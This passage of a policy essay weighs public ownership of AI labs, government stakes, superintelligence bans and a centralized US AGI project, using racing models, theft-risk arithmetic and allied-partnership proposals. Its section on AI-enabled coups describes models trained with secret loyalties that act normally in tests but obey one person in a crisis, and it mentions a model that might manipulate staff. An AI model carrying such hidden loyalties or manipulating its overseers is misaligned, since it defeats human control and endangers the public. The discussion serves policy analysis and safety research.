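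The public option's weakness is scale. Sitaraman and Pascal criticized existing federal programs as too small and too reliant on private computing. The president had requested $455 million for one of these programs, the Energy Department's FASST initiative. Anthropic raised more than 140 times that amount in a single funding round in May 2026. A public lab with a budget like FASST's could not match the best private models. It could still do work that companies neglect because of low profits, such as improving veterans' benefits, perhaps by adapting an open-weight model.

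### Private labs under public rules

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer rejects every form of government ownership. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization, and equity stakes and profit-sharing deals "soft". In his view, both assume that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and that markets reveal this by letting many companies try. Officials who co-owned the labs would have to pick which firms and technical methods to support. He would deal with AI's harms through taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

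This is a good argument against a state monopoly, but a much weaker one against a public lab that competes with private ones, since that lab would add another attempt. Sitaraman and Pascal also dispute how well the market works, because dominant technology companies have often suppressed rivals. Their warning applies better to cloud computing, which a few large companies control, than to AI models, where the leading labs keep overtaking each other.

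The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett have argued for nationalizing parts of the industry, partly because public money funded the early research and the public produced much of the training data. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, responds that AI is several industries. Start-ups that build apps pose little risk of catastrophe, he argues, and export controls and testing can deal with chips. He concedes that the case for state control is strongest for frontier models, but expects nationalization to make AI slower to develop and less capable, though possibly safer. People who fear superintelligence would accept that trade, so his objection will mostly persuade readers who worry more about falling behind.

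OpenAI wants private companies to build frontier models under federal rules. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress require developers of the most capable models to submit them for testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, before release. CAISI could recommend fixes but not block a model, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Developers would have to publish the findings and their response, hire an outside auditor every year and report serious incidents. Federal law would replace state laws on the same risks.

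OpenAI also argues that democratic governments must set the rules and that no one lab should decide how fast AI develops. Those positions are hard to reconcile with its proposal to leave each release to the developer. Under the proposal, a lab could publish CAISI's warning about a dangerous model and release the model the same day. Congress could prevent this without public ownership by letting CAISI block a release, with a deadline and a right of appeal.

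### What a minority stake controls

In June 2026 President Trump said he wanted to discuss government stakes in AI companies with their executives, and that the stakes "could be given to the American public". OpenAI had proposed something similar that April, a "Public Wealth Fund" that could pay citizens directly. In July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had floated the idea of each leading AI company giving up a 5 percent stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*).

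Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026) cites a value of about $42.6 billion for a 5 percent stake in OpenAI. That is roughly $125 for each American. Trump predicted that "the public will become very rich", but that would take much larger stakes or an extraordinary rise in the labs' value.

Owning shares gives the government a claim on profits and, usually, votes at shareholder meetings. With 5 percent of the votes, it could not choose a lab's directors, let alone decide whom the lab served or which model it released. The government got even less power when it took 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025), because it accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Before the government owned any shares, Trump had called on Intel's chief executive to resign,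 so his influence over the company came from the presidency.

A government can also get control with almost no ownership. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the US government received a single "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A similar share in an AI lab could let officials veto the sale of a model abroad. The rights attached to a proposed stake can therefore matter more than its size.

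Bernie Sanders' American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would go much further than OpenAI's plan. It would make companies hand over 50 percent of their stock and give the government voting shares and board seats, according to Fortune (2026). Even half the shares might not give the government control of Anthropic, which set up a trust to choose most of its directors, unless the law overrode that arrangement. Fortune also reports that the administration would probably need Congress's approval to hold even donated shares.

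A sovereign wealth fund normally invests a government's surplus revenue (Schena, 2026). The US government runs large deficits, so this fund would depend on the companies' shares, which would give the government a conflict of interest. Abdullahi (2026) also raises this problem in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. An order like the one that shut down Fable 5 would reduce the value of the public's investment. Taking the same stake in every lab would stop officials from favoring one company, but the government would still profit from lenient rules for the whole industry.

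The labs may see a government stake as an advantage. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own losses. Techdirt's Mike Masnick sees their offers as payments to keep Trump from attacking them. Both explanations are guesses about motive, but they point to the same danger, that a government with a stake would find it harder to punish a lab or let it fail. A tax on AI profits would raise money with less of this problem, since the government would not own shares whose price it had to protect. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, did not completely oppose the government taking stock but thought there were better ways to reach Senator Sanders's goals.

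### Nationalization and a ban in Congress

The phrase "potential nationalization" in Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill was not new. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would have the Energy Department set up a program to evaluate advanced AI. According to the text on congress.wiki, the program would also draw up options, including nationalization, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The energy secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The bill would not itself nationalize any company, so a takeover would need another law.

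Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban artificial superintelligence under either public or private ownership. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and it has not become law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders cited the Hugging Face incident, which involved more than a thousand OpenAI agents.

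In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar write that under the bill "no person or entity" may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. Courts usually presume that "person" in a federal law excludes the government, so the ban would bind the Pentagon only if "entity", or a clearer phrase, covered it. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place.

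The ban's definition of superintelligence includes any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Opponents could argue that existing models already qualify. The ban also conflicts with Sanders' plan for a public fund, because a pause would cut the value of the fund's shares. A government that expected to pay citizens from AI profits would find a ban much harder to pass.

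### Would a public lab answer to voters?

Supporters of public ownership say that elected officials, unlike founders, answer to the public. Voters can remove a president, but they judge a president on many issues at once, and a public lab would probably keep much of its most dangerous work secret. Its managers also couldn't easily challenge an unlawful order in court, as Anthropic did. Thierer lists free speech among the things government ownership would endanger, and a state that owned a popular chatbot could shape what the chatbot told people about the government.

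Americans distrust both big technology companies and the government. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a June 2026 poll in which voters feared big technology companies more than big government. But CBS News found that most Americans doubted government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI.

Schneier and Sanders have better evidence about the influence of profit. People who feared corporate control of AI founded OpenAI and then Anthropic, and both became large corporations competing for investors' money. A public lab would have no shareholders to please and no need to sell advertising. Public ownership would remove these commercial reasons for racing but leave the military ones. Hegseth's AI strategy put speed ahead of alignment, even though he had no profit motive.

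### Would the researchers stay?

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the former lab employee jhallard argues that the government could ruin a lab by taking control of it. Frontier models have no reliable recipe. Building one takes luck as well as researchers' unwritten judgment and experience, which officials can't seize along with the computers. Many of the most important researchers are already rich and care more about the work than about another million dollars. They can also change jobs easily because California doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements.

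The essay describes a hypothetical case in which the government forces Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it stops refusing military requests. Anthropic delivers the model, but staff work fewer late nights and become more careful to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, probably starting with those who work on alignment. Their teams reorganize, which delays other projects. Investors worry that the government will take the company's secrets, and new funding becomes harder to get. Officials then rescue the company in return for board seats, and security clearances divide its staff. The government ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind.

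Events have not supported every step in the essay's sequence. Anthropic fought publicly with the president in February 2026 and raised $65 billion three months later, so political risk alone did not deter investors. But Anthropic had refused the government's terms, which may have encouraged its staff to stay. The essay's sequence begins when a lab is forced to comply, which has not yet happened to any frontier lab. OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, and a senior hardware leader resigned, but the company kept releasing leading models.

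Lower pay would make staff more likely to leave under Schneier and Sanders's plan. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at around $200,000, while jhallard notes that Meta offered some researchers tens of millions of dollars. A contractor could pay more than a federal agency, as contractors already do at the national laboratories. But money alone isn't enough, since Meta hired top people from its rivals and still had not caught up with them when the essay appeared.

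The researchers' power to resist may not last. The labs are trying to automate their own research, and AI now writes most of the leading labs' code. If a lab came to depend on 15 executives instead of 200 researchers, jhallard argues, officials could control it with the methods they use on defense contractors. The government could then gain control by waiting. This would weaken the practical objection to public ownership, but it would also remove a safeguard, because staff could no longer slow down a dangerous order by quitting.

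### Public ownership without military control

A publicly owned lab doesn't have to belong to the military. Schneier and Sanders want civilian agencies in charge, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would put its evaluation program in the Energy Department. A wealth fund would make the government a shareholder without giving the military authority over models. Private ownership doesn't prevent military involvement either, since OpenAI and Google already supply models for classified work.

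The law that created a public lab would largely determine its military role by naming the department in charge and the uses it could allow. Civilian management alone would not rule out military work. The Energy Department is a civilian agency, and it has laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Public ownership would also end a company's right to refuse a government customer. Congress could replace that right with a ban on particular uses, which would be harder for a president to drop than a contract term. Someone outside the lab's chain of command would also need to check that officials obeyed the ban.

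### What Americans tell pollsters

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults whether they supported or opposed Bernie Sanders' plan to make AI companies hand over 50 percent of their shares to a publicly owned fund. Half the sample read that "a Senator" had proposed the bill, and 69 percent of them supported it. When the question named Sanders, support was 64 percent overall and 48 percent among Republicans.

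These numbers probably overstate firm support, because respondents had no "not sure" option and the question didn't mention compensation or any effect on investment. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half of the big AI companies* also objects to the survey's wording.

Two polls from August 2025 show how much wording affects support for government ownership of companies. Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025) reported that only 23 percent of voters thought it appropriate for the government to take significant ownership of a private company. In the other poll, reported by The Washington Times, 62 percent said the government "should have a stake" in companies that are part of national security and receive taxpayer support. The second question included two reasons to say yes. A CNBC poll in July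 2026 again found voters wary of government ownership, according to Opinion Today (2026).

Fewer polls cover state operation of AI as well as ownership. People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) reports that far more Democratic voters supported "public ownership and operation" of AI than opposed it. The author, who favors nationalization, commissioned the poll, and the result does not cover Republicans or independents.

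Public opinion on control of AI depends on what the government wants to do. In February 2026, during the Anthropic dispute, 53 percent said AI companies should be allowed to keep their technology out of uses like domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29 percent said they must give the military full access, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). In Verasight's June survey, 49 percent said the government "should generally have the final say" in disputes over AI safety, against 15 percent for the companies, and 81 percent supported letting it block a risky release. Many Americans seem to want both: companies that can refuse dangerous uses of their technology and a government that can block dangerous products. The state doesn't need to own the labs for either.

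## Would one government-led project be safer than competing labs?

A centralized project would replace competing companies with a single government-led program to develop the most advanced AI. It would stop American labs from racing each other, though not from racing China, and it might make their models harder to steal. The main danger is that a few officials would control the most powerful AI systems, with no domestic competitor able to check them. Nobody has run such a project, so most predictions about it rest on assumptions about how officials, companies and China would behave.

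### From *Situational Awareness* to the Genesis Mission

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the idea in June 2024 with an essay series called *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) project by 2027 or 2028. AGI usually means AI that at least matches people at nearly all mental tasks. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the government could form a joint venture with the labs and cloud companies without owning the labs, and deal with them much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing.

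That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea its first recommendation. Its *2024 Report to Congress* called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX rating" for AI supplies, the highest priority the Pentagon can give an order under the Defense Production Act. Neither measure would merge any labs, so the proposal was closer to a very large defense contract than to a new Manhattan Project.

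A later proposal, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), bases its case on espionage. It describes the frontier labs as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has agents or access inside them. The conviction of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, makes infiltration plausible, but one case can't establish that spies have reached every lab.

Trump administration officials have compared their AI efforts to the Manhattan Project but have done less to copy its structure. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. That November, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which officials also compared to the Manhattan Project. It gives scientists AI tools and access to the national laboratories' supercomputers. In July 2026, the Energy Department chose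 the first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, and universities lead 168 of them, according to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* ("The US formally launches the Genesis Mission"), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). The program leaves the competing AI labs free to keep competing. The Super Intelligence Force could not merge them either, because it had no budget or legal authority of its own when Trump announced it (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

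Aschenbrenner considers a government project inevitable. The research group Forethought disagrees in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It argues that rising costs push toward fewer labs but not necessarily toward one, because two projects could split the revenue and both make money if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to build. It adds that officials who want involvement can get it through contracts. Events up to December 2026 fit Forethought's view better, although Aschenbrenner's deadline has not yet passed. The government has bought from, tested and restricted several competing labs without merging any.

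In a September 2026 strategy paper, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarizes in *Import AI 473*, RAND recommended keeping the choice open. Because nobody knows which path to superintelligence is best, RAND wants the government to invest in understanding frontier systems, in ways to verify international agreements, and in emergency plans. These investments would better prepare the government to run a centralized project without committing it to one.

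### What the project would pool

A full merger would combine the labs' researchers, compute and model weights. Researchers who now repeat each other's work could share methods. If four equal labs combined their chips, one training run could use up to four times as much computing as any one lab could use alone, provided the project stopped using those chips to serve customers or test competing ideas. Guards and security engineers would have fewer systems to protect. One body would decide when to train a model, use it internally, or release or sell it.

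The government might be able to force much of this without buying a lab. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the government could use the Defense Production Act to claim so many chips that nobody else could train a frontier model. She notes that lawyers dispute whether the act allows this.

A government could centralize only part of AI development. In one design from Forethought, a central project would do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models slightly behind its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. In another, the labs would stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The second design could provide much of the safety benefit that people expect from merging the labs, while centralizing only the authority to approve training.

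### Would it end the race?

Labs that compete to be first may cut corners on safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team in the model has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The chance that the winning team's AI causes a disaster is 1 − *s*.

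Each team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses a safety level of *s*. The second team can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*, which is also its expected score if it does. If it lets the leader win, its expected score is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader has to keep its safety at or below that level to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Doubling the lead reduces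 that chance to 60 percent.

Adding teams usually shrinks the leader's advantage. If capabilities are spread randomly and evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two teams falls from one-third with two teams to one-fifth with four. At maximum enmity, going from two teams to four raises the average chance of disaster from 67 to 80 percent. A team with no rivals chooses perfect safety, which is the mathematical case for a single project. These percentages follow entirely from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

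A merger of American labs would leave at least one Chinese rival. The original model gives every team the same enmity, but varying it shows what a merger might change. Suppose the leading American lab is 0.1 ahead of another American lab and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese one. If the American competitor wouldn't much mind losing (*e* = 0.25), it limits the leader's safety level to 0.4, while the Chinese lab, at maximum enmity, limits it to 0.3. Because the Chinese lab sets the lower limit, merging the American labs would improve safety only if it lengthened the lead over China. But if the American competitor's enmity were 0.5, it would limit the leader to 0.2, and a merger would raise safety to 0.3 even with the same lead over China.

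Nobody knows whether a merger would lengthen the lead. Forethought expects that combined computing power would speed up the project, but that bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down. China might respond by merging its own labs. The project's leaders might also find it politically hard to use any lead to improve safety, since officials who had told Congress that the country must beat China to AGI would struggle to explain a six-month pause.

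Some evidence suggests that competition weakens safety commitments. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its own required safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. But competitors also look for each other's mistakes. Amazon, which develops its own AI models, found the way around Fable 5's safeguards. A merged project would have no American competitor with the skill and motive to do this.

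The government can also reduce racing without merging the labs. When the heads of three competing labs backed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, they were asking for a rule that would bind their rivals too. Congress could pass such a rule, or officials could use the Defense Production Act's protection for voluntary agreements. *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out these options. It also assumes that a team with enough time knows how to make its AI safe, but no lab can yet claim to know how to make superintelligence safe.

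### Would it be harder to steal from?

A simple calculation favors a single project. Suppose four labs each have a 10 percent chance of having their model weights stolen over some period, and that the thefts are independent. The chance that all four keep their weights is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent, which leaves a 34 percent chance that at least one loses them. By this measure, a single project is safer as long as its risk stays below 34 percent, which is more than three times the risk at each lab.

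But the thefts are probably not independent. Labs buy similar chips, rent from the same cloud companies and hire each other's staff. A flaw in equipment they all use could expose all four at once. In the extreme case, where a method works against every lab or none, the chance of at least one theft is only 10 percent, and the project would be safer only if its own risk were lower. If instead a spy agency had the staff to rob only one lab at a time, so that two thefts never happened in the same period, the chance would be 40 percent. The risk the project must stay below is therefore somewhere between 10 and 40 percent, and no public data narrows it down.

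The project's own risk is just as uncertain. It would have more money for security than any single lab and closer help from intelligence agencies, but it would also be the most valuable target in the world. Forethought expects rival states to try harder to breach it, and perhaps earlier, before the project had finished its defenses. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings for spies to target than the separate labs did.

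The calculation also counts every theft equally, even though a thief who robbed the project would get the combined work of all four labs instead of one lab's model. For a criminal group that needs only a fairly good model, the weakest lab is the easiest target, and a merger would remove it. But China has the resources to go after the strongest target. Forethought therefore thinks centralization would do more to keep models from spreading widely than to keep them from China.

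Merging the labs may not be necessary to protect them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield describes what it could take to resist a determined state. Researchers might have to work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones, submit to investigations of their finances and private lives, and ask permission to attend a conference abroad. A lab that did this alone would lose staff to its competitors, so it would be much easier if the government imposed the same rules on every lab and helped pay for them. Secrecy and vetting have limits, though. Klaus Fuchs passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos.

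### Who would control it?

Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that a single Western project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Competing labs have to sell good models to stay in business, so the public gets access to models close to the best. A monopoly could keep its best models for itself and the government, and fewer outsiders would know enough to expose its wrongdoing. Because a president has limited time, a single project would also probably work more closely with the White House than any of several labs could.

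The worst outcome would be a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, examines this danger. Seizing a country by force requires many people to cooperate, such as soldiers, police and officials, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt can fail. AI that could do these people's jobs would remove that check.

The researchers worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to an institution's leaders, systems with secret loyalties, and leaders who have exclusive access to powerful AI capabilities such as hacking and military planning. A secret loyalty could begin with a few employees who train a model to behave normally in tests but follow one person's orders in a crisis. If several labs supplied the government, the compromised model wouldn't run every agency, and other companies' models could help inspect it. Under a single project, every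 important system might be built from the same model.

Aschenbrenner thinks private control is more dangerous than government control. He argues that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and that nobody would let Elon Musk command the nuclear arsenal. He writes that courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the state for centuries, but that the labs' own governance collapsed the first time anyone tested it. He appears to mean OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

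He is right that no executive should hold such power. But a lab can't easily dominate a country while several others have similar models, so his argument is strongest against a private monopoly. It doesn't show that a public monopoly would be safe. The officers he relies on can refuse an order only if they are needed to carry it out, and he expects superintelligence to replace most of the existing US arsenal by the early 2030s.

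Gibbons compares lab executives with the US president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. Her comparison highlights the danger of letting one person make such large decisions. A centralized project would not remove that danger by itself, because it could move decisions from several executives to one president. A law would also have to require that other people, such as an independent board, approve those decisions.

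Military command would make these problems worse. Classification would stop worried employees from warning the public and could keep them from telling most members of Congress. The models would also be close to weapons and intelligence systems from the start. Commanders want systems that carry out orders, while *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends models that refuse to help anyone seize power. A model could in principle follow lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, but somebody would have to decide in advance how it tells them apart. The Pentagon has already treated Claude's refusals as evidence of unreliability, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that argument.

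The armed forces have useful traditions, including an oath to the Constitution and long experience guarding dangerous weapons. A civilian project that answered only to the president could be just as open to abuse as a military one. There is good historical evidence that coups depend on cooperation. The claim that AI will make cooperation unnecessary is still a forecast, but the armed forces already use commercial models for targeting and planning.

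### How might China respond?

Belfield argues that a country that believes it can't win the race can accept American dominance, negotiate, or use threats and sabotage. The third option is the subject of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI.

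*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no major power would let a rival gain control of superintelligence, since that rival could then disarm or dominate everyone else. A threatened country would first spy on the project, then damage its training runs with covert cyberattacks, and, if those failed, attack its power plants or data centers. Because every country could do this, each would hesitate to seek dominance. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It opposes an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence on the grounds that China would notice it and try to stop it.

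States sabotage each other's technology. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, but Iran soon replaced them. Iran struck Amazon's data centers in March 2026, but it did so during a war that had already begun. Neither case shows that China would bomb a data center in Texas during peacetime and risk nuclear retaliation.

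Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals can't reliably see when a project is close to superintelligence. Satellites can count cooling units but can't detect a better training method, so a government might attack because of a false alarm or miss the real breakthrough. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), the forecaster Peter Wildeford also questioned whether an attack would do enough damage. Destroying a data center might delay the project by only months, because the researchers would keep their knowledge and copies of the weights stored elsewhere would survive.

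These criticisms weaken the claim that sabotage would keep the peace, but a centralized project could still be sabotaged. A country that can't tell how far along its rival is may attack earlier. One huge site is also easier to find and disable than several sites with different owners. Forethought also raises the possibility that China might blockade Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips.

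A single project could make negotiation easier, since China would have one program to inspect and one government to hold responsible. But China could also trust the project less if its stated purpose was to beat China. China's reaction is the least certain part of the debate, because outsiders know little about how its leaders judge the danger of superintelligence.

### Safeguards for a centralized project

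Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralize AI development. She interviewed experts and proposed seven safeguards in case it does.

| Safeguard | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Technical staff report at fixed intervals, after each set increase in computing, and whenever a listed dangerous ability appears |
| Pauses | Any technical employee can stop a training run, and longer stops need more senior approval |
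| Board | Civilian experts have legal power to block training and internal use |
| Audit and risk estimates | One team checks whether the safeguards work, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe |
| Crisis planning | A separate office tracks rivals and prepares for events such as theft, threats of war or a coup |
| Verification | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries obey limits on AI |
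| Automated research | The board limits how far AI may speed up AI research |

Several of these proposals borrow from existing practice, such as the cord that workers on Toyota's assembly lines can pull to stop production when they see a problem. In the AI project, an employee would contact a designated senior colleague, who would stop the run. That colleague would stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. An employee could misuse this power to sabotage the project, so any stop of more than about an hour would need a manager's approval.

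The board would vote at several points, including before training, after initial training, before the project's own staff used the model, and before the model got access to new systems. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk was acceptably low, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for a model much more capable than those of 2025, so the project would probably have to stop for long periods.

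Pauses are the most demanding part of the plan and the hardest to reconcile with a race. They would be credible only if the president couldn't dismiss board members who voted for them. The closest existing model for the board is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in June 2025 Trump fired one of its members, Christopher Hanson, without giving a specific reason. A law could restrict such dismissals, but courts might not uphold it.

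The office that tracks rivals would be separate from the teams building AI, so that nobody could exaggerate China's progress to justify moving faster. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating the mistake of the Manhattan Project's founders, who raced a German bomb program that barely existed. But accurate intelligence can also make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that know more about each other's capabilities generally take greater risks, because a team close behind the leader can see exactly how much safety it must give up to win.

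The limit on automated research would help people keep up with checking the work, which has become more urgent since 2025 as AI does a growing share of the labs' research. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need to do 30 times as much checking. The project could avoid this by setting a maximum speed for research. Competing labs would find such a limit much harder to accept unless a law applied it to all of them.

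Most of the other safeguards don't need a merger. Congress could require private labs to report dangerous abilities, protect employees who raise concerns and submit safety cases to an independent board. A single project's one real advantage here is that it could apply a strict limit without losing customers to a less careful American competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse's study doesn't address the wider problem of concentrated power, although her crisis plans cover an attempted coup by the project's own staff. The response might be an emergency shutdown or military intervention, which would be little help if the armed forces were part of the plot.

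### Would an allied partnership be better?

Belfield proposes a partnership led by the United States, with allied governments and leading companies as members. He ranks it against private labs and a purely national project.

| Property | Private labs | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
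| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are Belfield's own judgments. He puts the national project first only for security, and behind private labs on racing, peace and misuse. He reasons that other countries would fear a project that one government controlled in secret. If Washington had to inform several allies before a major training run, a surprise attack would be harder to plan, and China might worry less.

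The allies would also bring resources. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories need, and Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC. Allies could also share the cost. Belfield expected a single training run to cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade, too much for almost any company. But private investors have kept paying, so cost alone probably won't force the labs to join a public project soon.

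The weakest part of the proposal is the allies' lack of power. Belfield thinks the United States would probably make the decisions, while other members could object or leave. He compares the partnership to the F-35 fighter program, in which allies share costs but Washington gets first access to the aircraft. That program is notorious for running late and over budget. Members without a vote could do little to prevent misuse. Britain's experience with the atomic bomb and Fable 5 also suggests that helping Washington doesn't guarantee access.

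An agreement could give the allies real votes. *The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) explores projects that several governments would run together. One model is Intelsat, the satellite network that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. Members' votes depended on how much they invested, and the American share began at 61 percent. Forethought describes this model as treating AGI like commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon. The United States might accept it because it could keep the largest share, but if it could outvote all the other members together, they would have little more protection than under Belfield's plan. Requiring a larger majority for dangerous decisions would protect them better.

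Belfield would start with a pilot. The partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, train one frontier model under strict safety rules, and expand only if that went well. Private projects would join later, and talks with rivals would come last. A pilot has a big advantage over an immediate merger, because governments could find out, while they still had the existing labs to fall back on, whether a joint project can keep secrets, retain researchers and stop a training run when its safety staff object.
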